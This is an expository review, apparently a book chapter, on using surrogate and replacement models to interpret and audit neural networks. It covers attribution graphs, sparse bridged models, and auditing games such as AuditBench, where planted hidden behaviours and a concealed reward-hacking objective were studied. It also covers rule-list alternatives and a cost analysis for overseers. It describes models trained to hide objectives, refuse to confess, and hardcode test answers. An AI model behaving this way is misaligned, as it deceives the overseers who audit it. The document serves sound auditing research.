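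The results are often close to the prediction but don't match it exactly. Haiku normally answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have produced 92, as though it had added 6 to 6, but Haiku answered 91.

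More systematic tests gave similar results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The case studies were also fairly easy tests to pass, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. The graphs seem accurate enough to suggest which broad steps a model takes, but not to predict the effect of changing any single feature.

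### Sparse models with bridges

Another approach is to build a language model that is easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuit, or part of the model needed for a simple task, was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. The circuit that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

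An interpretable model is a surrogate only if it is connected to the network under study. Gao and colleagues connected a sparse model to a dense one with *bridges*, which translate activations between the two at each layer. They trained the sparse model so that a computation could switch from one model to the other partway through and still give nearly the dense model's output. They then changed a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from "double" to "single" and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

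An unbridged sparse model also gave researchers a useful test for dense models. Its circuit for nested lists counts open brackets by averaging over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the count and cause mistakes. The sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. Similarly, in the Pong case, researchers used a readable agent to decide what to test on agents they couldn't read.

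The bridging results are preliminary and come from four-layer models. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to explain a whole frontier model. They suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow set of inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception. Much remains unreadable even in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automated procedure found readable descriptions for up to 20 to 30 percent of the nonzero weights that strongly affected predictions, compared with at most 3 percent in a dense model.

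### The auditing game

None of this shows that an auditor with a replacement network finds more problems. To test that, researchers plant a flaw in a language model, much as Liu and Yang did in their stroke models, and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective, which means getting high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend. Research teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

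Three successes in four attempts are weak evidence of what any one tool contributed, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a replay of the game with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent suspected from an interpretability tool's output that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model.

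A single agent found the hidden objective in only 13 percent of runs, and agents often got stuck on their early ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic calls interpretability tools and training-data search "key to winning" the game. This is the most favourable result for such tools in an audit. But the researchers also used this game to develop the agents, which may have raised the scores. Many outside auditors would also have no training data to search.

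The auditors in AuditBench and in the later study of prompt edits were also AI agents, not people. Anthropic found that its agents sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation. The results of both studies are therefore only a rough guide to how much the same tools would help a human auditor.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

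The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, for 896 runs per tool. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to activations. With this tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many different texts, the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant, and the agent read the continuations. Two other tools in which a helper model wrote the prompts reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

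Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped with some behaviours. The autoencoder tool ran 50 general questions through the audited model, listed the most active features at one layer and discarded places where the features had no common theme. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features about AI governance had prompted it to ask about specific laws. But the agent succeeded 14 times with another tool that reads activations, and 15 times with each of two helper-written tools.

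The 58.0 percent average should also be read with some caution. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6 or 82.6 percent of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the models not to confess. The average therefore implies a success rate of only about 31 percent on models trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may simply reproduce similar text when asked to continue a plain text. A flaw that arose in ordinary training might be harder to elicit.

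### Why evidence doesn't always lead to an answer

A tool can display the right evidence without helping the agent find the behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that agents often don't use the tools they have. In two-thirds of runs where they could have used plain-text completion without a helper model, they never tried it. Much of the helper model's benefit probably came from doing this work for them.

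Tools can also lead an agent away from a better approach. Some agents received summaries of conversations from Petri, a program that tests models for dangerous behaviour. They questioned the audited model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to check ideas from the summaries. They succeeded 30.9 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent for agents with chat alone.

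Even a relevant feature may not be enough for an auditor to find the problem. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the cheating. A person who knew how programmers cheat on tests might have made the connection.

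Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the models available in late 2026, so its trouble with the autoencoder may be partly due to its own limits.

### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used stronger agents and studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a language model on real user conversations, looks for unexpected responses, and edits the prompt to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After CHIVE renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread the line in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

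For each such experiment, a predictor, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The predictor could use one of three tools up to five times per question, or no tool. This is counterfactual simulation, with a no-explanation baseline like Hase and Bansal's.

The table covers the tools in the two studies that read or change activations. Only one of them is a replacement network in the sense used here.

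| Tool | What the auditor gets | Replacement network? | AuditBench | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Active features, with labels or themes | Yes, but used only to read activations | Little benefit | No gain |
| Activation oracle | Answers to questions about activations | No | Better than chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours | No gain |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A written description of each activation | No | Not tested | No gain |
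| Logit lens | Next-token guesses from a middle layer | No | Little benefit | Not tested |
| Steering vector | Responses after a change to the activations | No | Mixed | Not tested |

Karvonen and colleagues tested three predictors on 1,294 questions about Gemma. Each score below is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

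| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini noticeably worse. Allowing more tool calls didn't help. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings, but it found none, so weak agents are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

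The predictors did use the tools. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. This made it right more often when the edit had none (81 percent, up from 74) and less often when the edit mattered (63 percent, down from 73). In one case, Gemma had looked up the streamer "xqc" because that name was a default setting in an unrelated part of the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, it had identified where the name came from.

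Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only three of 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that they helped because narrow training leaves something in the activations that has no source in the prompt. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active before the model answers, although nothing in the conversation mentions it. This strategy works for secret-word models, and similar ones work for the model in Marks and colleagues' game.

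Gemma's misreading of "max" and "min" leaves no such trace. The cause was in the prompt, and an unusual concept wouldn't reveal which of the prompt's many details mattered. If this explanation is right, success in an auditing game is weak evidence of how well a tool explains ordinary mistakes. It could still be fair evidence of how well the tool finds deliberately hidden objectives, if real ones leave similar traces.

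CHIVE doesn't settle whether replacement networks are useful in general, because it never ran a replacement model or drew an attribution graph. It used sparse autoencoders to list features one position at a time, and an attribution graph is meant to show the connections that such lists leave out. Karvonen and colleagues raise the possibility that activations alone can't reveal causes and that an auditor needs the circuits. The predictors also couldn't change a feature and watch the result, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome they had to predict. In an actual audit, they could edit the prompt. Attribution graphs might work better than feature lists, though they would probably do poorly when the connection runs through attention.

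### No deception mechanism in the proxy

An auditor who finds no mechanism of deception in a replacement network can't conclude that the original model has none. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues explain that two networks can produce the same outputs by different procedures, so the replacement may lack a mechanism that the original has, or have one that the original lacks. They call this the proxy fidelity problem, and it can cause either false assurance or a false alarm.

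The missing mechanism could be in the error terms, as almost everything was for the scrambled request for malware, or in the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. A feature with an innocent label might also contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that checks 1,000 features chosen for their links to malicious behaviour, finds nothing and declares the model safer. The team would miss any harmful feature whose label had kept it off the list.

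Better reconstruction would reduce the problem but not remove it. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder with no error on its training text could still have learned a different function from the original model's, and that the difference would appear only on unfamiliar inputs. The certified bounds discussed earlier under fidelity limit such differences, but only one layer at a time and near known inputs. Barez and colleagues suggest training proxies to respond as the original does when researchers change internal values. In the meantime, they ask auditors to report how much of the model they examined and with which tools, rather than state that no deception mechanism exists.

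### Features as leads

Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody has to trust the proxy. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses, which they then test on the original model. The agent that found the hidden scepticism about AI regulation likewise took an idea from the autoencoder and then questioned the model, so its conclusion didn't depend on the autoencoder being faithful.

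This is a good answer when a feature points to something, but it doesn't help with a clean result, which gives the auditor nothing to test. Leads also take time to follow up, and bad ones can do more harm than good. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have. Agents followed up these false confessions, and their success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

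A lead is also less useful if the auditor would have thought of it anyway. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model ignored a calculator's wrong answer because it had already worked out the right one. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Four cases from one paper are too few to generalise from, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. Still, an auditor could ask a language model for guesses before building a replacement network.

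Guessing works less well as a substitute when the auditor doesn't yet know anything is wrong, or can't check the guess by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues point to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 report on the model's testing. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model knew it was being tested without saying so, and for unspoken reasoning about how its answers would be graded. Auditors already suspect these things, so the tools mostly provide evidence for or against an existing idea. Anthropic had no known right answer to check that evidence against, and most of the examples came with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

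Imperfect evidence from a replacement network can still justify an experiment on the original model. If a feature seems to represent "this is a test", an auditor can suppress it in the original model and see whether the model behaves worse. Clearly worse behavior would be a reason for concern even if the feature's label were slightly wrong. If nothing changed, the feature might be irrelevant, or the model might also represent the test in a way that the replacement network missed.

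## Why not deploy a transparent model instead?

If examiners can't trust five rules as a description of the bank's network, the bank could drop the network and use a set of rules to decide loans instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should generally do this when a decision can seriously harm someone. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

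### "Explanations must be wrong"

Rudin begins by arguing that a surrogate that agreed with the network on every input would make the network unnecessary. If the surrogate disagrees on some inputs, it describes the network incorrectly there. With 90 percent agreement, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Someone who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust the explanation of any given case and so, Rudin concludes, can't trust the network either.

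A perfect surrogate can replace the network only if it is global. A local surrogate can match the network exactly around one loan applicant, but it can't replace the network, because explaining the next applicant requires querying the network again.

Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a particular case, which also makes the 90 percent figure less of a problem. If the rules and the network both refuse an applicant, that applicant isn't among the 6 percent on whom they differ. But the examiner still doesn't know whether the network refused the applicant for the reason stated in the rules. Rudin makes this point separately, using her reading of the COMPAS dispute, in which a surrogate attributes a prediction of rearrest to race when the original model used only age and criminal history. This objection is more serious because it applies even to a surrogate with perfect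 fidelity. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

A summary can still describe the whole model's behaviour, such as roughly what share of applicants the network refuses, regardless of why. That doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them. Rudin's argument therefore applies much more strongly to explanations of single decisions than to descriptions of a model's overall behaviour.

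People can distrust an explanation of a network without distrusting the network. A hospital might have good evidence from a clinical trial that a network's diagnoses are reliable, and a poor surrogate wouldn't weaken that evidence.

### The medical critics

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) agree with Rudin that a surrogate's explanation may not reflect how the network reached its output. They call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the network works. They add that changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation. A rule requiring a faithful explanation for every medical device could also push developers towards simpler, less accurate models.

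Babic and colleagues propose a different remedy from Rudin's. For diagnosis, they would accept an accurate black box and have regulators ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing much about the trials behind them. Where fairness is the main concern, as in allocating scarce dialysis machines, they would insist on a transparent model even if it were somewhat less accurate.

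Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are also sceptical in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* summarises the problem, which is that current methods can't tell a clinician why a model made its prediction for an individual patient. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still lists instability and limited fidelity among the failures of these methods.

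But these medical critics mostly object to using explanations to guide a patient's treatment or requiring them for a device's approval. Babic and colleagues say approximations may help researchers generate hypotheses to test. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit AI systems for flaws and biases. The critics therefore allow auditors to use surrogates in this way.

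### Where transparent models keep up

Rudin's recommendation costs little if a transparent model is as accurate as the network. She argues that this is common for structured data, meaning records with a modest number of meaningful fields, such as age or income. Her best-known example predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these applies:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
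- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, although COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. A long questionnaire leaves more room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of the entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent.

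An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by balancing errors against the number of rules. Fitting a surrogate involves the same tradeoff, but CORELS fits its rules to real outcomes rather than a network's outputs. If the penalty for each rule is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such models to exist. A limited dataset often allows many models that are almost equally accurate but work differently, which is called the Rashomon effect. If these models are numerous and varied enough, at least one is probably simple. This is a good reason to look for a transparent model, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Vidal and Ferry take a similar view in their 2026 survey, where they ask which of several accurate models to choose and treat explanation as most important when transparency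 by design isn't feasible. The search has also become easier. They report that exact methods for choosing the best few features in a linear regression could handle up to a few thousand features in 2016, and that a 2026 method handles as many as 100,000.

Not all the evidence on structured data supports Rudin. In Eshbaugh's 2025 experiment on medical insurance, the network predicted costs better than a linear model fitted directly to the costs. An additive model or a small decision tree might have matched the network, but a bank or insurer would have to try them to find out.

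For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. To identify a sparrow, such a network might match the head to one training photograph and the throat to another, then add up the similarities. She reports that these networks were roughly as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. Experiments by Tomczyk and colleagues in 2026 undercut this claim, because the parts these networks displayed didn't account for their accuracy.

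Transparent models are even further from matching language models. Even the small weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues built in 2025 are only partly readable, and they need far more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. Some transparent agents play simple games well, but they usually need another program to turn the picture into a list of objects and positions first. No comparable list exists for an agent that browses the web or writes software.

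Rudin wrote in 2018 that, after working on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit, she had yet to find a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. That experience is relevant to the loan network but is weak evidence about a chatbot. She proposes two possible laws. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent model exists. The weaker would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. The weaker law seems easy to justify for lending, since fitting a few rule lists and additive models would cost a bank very little, and years of unexplained refusals would do much more harm.

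### Deploying the surrogate itself

A developer can also train a network, fit a surrogate to it and then put the surrogate to work in its place. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this for control problems, where a model repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, turns a trained network into a decision tree:

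1. Let the network control the system, and record the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records.
3. Let the tree take control, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the data and fit a new tree, giving more weight to situations where a bad action would be costly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

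The third step matters because a tree's mistakes can lead it into situations the network would never have reached. For the weights in the fourth step, let Q(s, a) be the total future reward if the system takes action *a* in situation *s* and the network takes over afterwards. Let V(s) be the reward if the network chooses every action. The weight is

V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) for any action a).

In the video game Pong, for example, the weight is small when the ball is far away and any move will do, but large when the wrong move would lose the point.

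| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Making a simulated robot run | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. An older method that treats all disagreements alike needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER.

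Once the tree is in control, its disagreements with the network matter only through their effect on performance. Bastani and colleagues prove that the reward lost by using tree *g* instead of the network is the sum, over all time steps, of the average value of

V(s) − Q(s, g(s))

in the situations the tree reaches. A disagreement costs nothing if the tree's action is just as good. In one of their examples, a large prize lies down a turning near the left end of a corridor, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy almost everywhere but misses the turning and wins nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and wins nearly the full amount. The policy with higher fidelity is far worse.

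In the simplified Pong game, the 31-node tree played perfectly in testing, but a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't have this flaw, so the discovery would have been a false alarm if the tree had been a surrogate for overseeing the network. Since the tree was to play the game itself, the flaw was real, and the researchers could repair it by adding one node. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses, given some assumptions about the ball's starting height and speed. That proof covers the model in use, whereas a proof about a surrogate wouldn't establish what the network does wherever the two disagree.

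If the bank decided loans with the five rules, the examiner would be reading the rules the bank actually uses, and applicants from the postcode that the network nearly always refuses would be treated like everyone else. The bank might lose money on some of the 6 percent of decisions that changed, but it could measure that loss using repayment records.

A bank with repayment records may not need the network, since it can fit rules to repayment directly. In Eshbaugh's insurance data, a linear model fitted to real costs beat one fitted to the network's outputs. But control problems usually have no record of the right action in each situation, so the network's actions are valuable as training examples. On the pole-balancing task, a method that trained decision trees without such examples scored only 104 out of 200, even after 200,000 practice runs.

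A tree that a computer can verify may still be too big for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through VIPER's deep trees themselves, and 9,757 nodes are too many for anyone to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER doesn't find the best trade-off between size and performance, so smaller trees may do as well. Verification also checks only the properties someone has specified, and it often needs a mathematical model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues had no such model of Atari Pong, so they could check how much the inputs can change before the tree's action does, but not whether the tree always wins.

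### Surrogates as idealisations

Where no transparent model is good enough to deploy, a surrogate may still be the most readable account of the network. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends this use against Rudin and Babic. Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different from the network and sometimes produce different outputs, but argues that they can still give people a significant degree of understanding.

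The defence rests on a comparison with science. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they didn't interact. Real molecules do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result, and leaving it out makes the main relationship clear. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. Fleisher gives three signs that a falsehood is an idealisation and not just an error, and argues that LIME shows all of them:

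- **It simplifies.** LIME replaces an intricate calculation with a short weighted sum.
- **It flags what makes no difference.** LIME greys out the parts of an image that barely affect the output.
- **It focuses on a pattern that matters to the user.** LIME considers small changes to an input, which are the ones a loan applicant could most easily make.

These signs aren't sufficient, because anyone can invent a simple model that is plainly false. The surrogate must also fit the network's behaviour and make useful predictions. Fleisher admits that current methods may often fail here, since LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most for the same output. So the argument shows that an unfaithful surrogate can provide understanding, but not that any particular one does. On Fleisher's account, understanding includes being able to use the information. The simulation studies tested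 roughly this ability, and the mostly small gains they found are not encouraging.

Much of Rudin's advice still applies despite the comparison, because a bank can replace its network with a rule list, while a physicist can't replace a gas with one that obeys the ideal gas law exactly. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to use the more understandable model when the two are comparably accurate.

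In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) argues that the gas law works mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it departs from the truth. They know, for example, that it fails at high pressure and that other equations do better there. But many people who receive explanations of AI decisions lack such knowledge. Even among the data scientists Kaur and colleagues surveyed, very few could accurately say what such explanatory charts meant. This is a particular problem for flagging, which works only if the user recognises the falsehood as deliberate. Someone who sees a grey patch may conclude that the network ignores that part of the picture.

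Whether an idealisation is harmless also depends on the question. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that saved computation by assuming that pollution from roads spread only five kilometres, while pollution from farms travelled much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. The five loan rules are similarly distorted. They may describe quite well how debt affects most applicants, but they are misleading about whether the bank treats postcodes equally.

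Sullivan suggests testing for such distortions by removing the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network's decision stays the same. Sullivan argues that passing this test for most inputs might be enough for someone looking for bugs or biases, but a person affected by a decision may want its actual reason, not the most probable one. For the loan network, an examiner could change the postcode on a sample of applications from every postcode. An examiner who knows that the rules leave out postcodes because of the limit of five has a reason to run this test, while one who doesn't know this could easily take the omission as evidence that postcodes don't matter.

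## When is an overseer better off with an imperfect surrogate?

How much the missing postcode should reassure an examiner depends on how often rules like these would reveal a postcode problem if the network had one. Three probabilities are enough to work this out:

- *p* is the probability, before anyone looks at the surrogate, that the network has the flaw.
- *s* is the probability that the surrogate shows the flaw if the network has it.
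- *a* is the probability that the surrogate shows the flaw if the network doesn't have it.

If the surrogate shows the flaw, the probability that the network has it becomes

ps / ( ps + (1 − p)a ).

If the surrogate looks clean, the probability becomes

p(1 − s) / ( p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − a) ).

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.2, s = 0.7 and a = 0.1. Of 100 networks, 20 have the flaw, and the surrogates show it for 14 of them. The surrogates also show it for 8 of the 80 networks without the flaw. So when a surrogate shows the flaw, the network has it in 14 cases out of 22, or about 64 percent. Of the 78 networks whose surrogates don't show the flaw, 6 have it, or about 8 percent.

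Suppose the surrogates usually miss this kind of flaw, perhaps because it affects too few people for the surrogate to include a rule about it, and *s* is really 0.1. Then 90 surrogates look clean, and 18 of those networks have the flaw. That is 20 percent, the same as the overseer's starting estimate. An overseer who still thinks *s* is 0.7 will believe the figure is 8 percent, and the 12-point difference is false assurance. Rereading the surrogate won't correct the error, because a clean surrogate looks the same whether *s* is 0.7 or 0.1.

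Whether the mistake matters depends on the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) works out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should test for it or treat it without testing. An overseer has a similar threshold for approval. If approving a flawed network loses 100 units and holding back a sound one loses 15, the overseer should approve a network only when the probability of a flaw is below 15/115, or about 13 percent. With no surrogate and no other tests, the overseer should hold back all 100 networks, losing 15 units on each of the 80 sound ones, or 1,200 in total. The table shows what happens if the overseer approves every network whose surrogate looks clean.

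| Per 100 networks | Surrogates show 70% of flaws | Surrogates show 10% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed networks approved | 6 | 18 |
| Sound networks held back | 8 | 8 |
| Total cost | 720 | 1,920 |

The surrogates save 480 units in the first case and lose 720 in the second. They break even when *s* is 0.46. An overseer who doesn't know whether *s* is above or below that figure can't tell whether relying on the surrogates helps.

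The value of *a* depends on what the overseer counts as evidence of a flaw. In Liu and Yang's stroke study, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. If any listed problem counts, *a* is about 0.88, and an alarm raises a 20 percent probability of a flaw to at most 22 percent. If only the first listed problem counts, and only when it passes a check on the model, *a* falls to 0.25 and *s* is about 0.94, so an alarm raises the probability to about 49 percent. GPT-6 Astra could also query the models, so an auditor with only a surrogate might do worse.

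### Finding a flaw and failing to find one

An overseer who can run the network can test any flaw that the surrogate shows. In the example, testing the 22 alarms would clear the 8 sound networks, so a high *a* adds testing time but needn't lead to a wrong decision. But the overseer has no specific flaw to test for in the 6 flawed networks with clean surrogates.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a related result about engineers who use a surrogate to search for good designs because real experiments are expensive. If the surrogate's predictions only influence which experiment comes next, and conclusions rest on real measurements alone, then even a terrible surrogate can only waste experiments, not make the conclusions less reliable. If the search counts predictions as measurements, it can fail completely. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which it always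 certifies the wrong design without running any experiments.

For an overseer, querying the network is the equivalent of taking a measurement. It protects only against flaws that someone thinks to test for.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) shows why taking more readings may not fill this gap. A probe is any instrument that takes a network's internal state and returns a reading. If a probe's readings for two loan applications differ, the internal states must differ too, so the network distinguishes between the applications at that point in the network. If the readings are the same, the states may be identical, or the probe may have merged two different states. Matching readings can therefore establish that a distinction is absent only if the probe loses no information from the state it reads.

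This result assumes that the reading depends only on the internal state and that two readings are either the same or different, with no noise or degrees of similarity. Mahran's wider theory also assumes that a network's output depends on its input only through its internal state, and that the network keeps no memory between queries. The theory treats any random seed as part of the input. Real measurements are noisy, and Mahran leaves open whether the wider theory extends to them.

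The result concerns proof, so it doesn't contradict the earlier calculation, in which a clean surrogate lowered the probability of a flaw from 20 to 8 percent. But that calculation needed a value for *s*, which the overseer has to get from somewhere other than the clean result.

A sparse autoencoder is a probe in this sense, and it merges states because it keeps only a few active features. A rule list is weaker evidence about the network because it never reads the network's state. The five loan rules treat two applications alike if they differ only in postcode, but that isn't evidence that the network does. The rules may also distinguish between applications that the network treats alike, as with job tenure. So an examiner can't assume, without checking, that the network makes a distinction just because the rules do.

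### Adding a surrogate or replacing other tests

Medical researchers have long had to decide where a new test belongs among existing ones. *Targeted test evaluation* distinguishes replacement, add-on and triage tests. Doctors use a replacement instead of the existing test, an add-on after it, and a triage test before it to determine which patients get it.

Suppose an overseer already has tests that catch a share *t* of flaws, with t = 0.8. If the overseer adds a surrogate and checks every alarm on the network, the share caught can't fall as long as the other tests continue as before. If the surrogate and the tests miss flaws independently, it rises to

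1 − (1 − s)(1 − t).

If the surrogate replaces the tests, the share caught is just *s*, so the overseer catches fewer flaws whenever *s* is below *t*.

| Per 100 networks, 20 of them flawed | s = 0.7 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed networks caught by tests alone | 16 | 16 |
| Caught by tests and surrogate together | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| Caught by surrogate alone | 14 | 2 |
| Surrogate alarms to check | 22 | 10 |

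Whether a surrogate that shows 70 percent of flaws is useful depends on the alternative. *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* makes this point about medical tests that detect 70 percent of patients with a disease, since existing tests may detect as many. A surrogate adds less if it catches mostly the same flaws as the other tests. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* suggests that researchers consider dropping one of two strongly correlated tests. In the stroke study, Liu and Yang's purpose-written program found all 24 planted flaws, so there were none left for GPT-6 Astra to add.

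Checking alarms also takes time. If each alarm takes a day to check, the overseer in the first column spends 22 days to catch 2.8 more flawed networks, or about eight days per network. In the second column, each additional flawed network takes 25 days to catch. The overseer might do better to spend those days on more of the ordinary tests.

Attention may be the larger cost. If reading the surrogate takes effort away from the other tests, so that they catch a share t − d instead of *t*, the surrogate helps only when

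s(1 − t) > (1 − s)d.

With s = 0.7, the other tests could lose up to 47 percentage points before the overseer was worse off, but with s = 0.1 they could lose only about 2. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar effect with other kinds of auditing tools. On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, agents were less successful with nine of twelve tools than with chat alone.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a model's input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. By the same argument, a surrogate adds nothing for an ideal overseer who has all the outputs used to fit it. It can help real people because their attention is limited and they can't take in 10,000 outputs, but its value then depends on how they use it, and it can leave them worse off.

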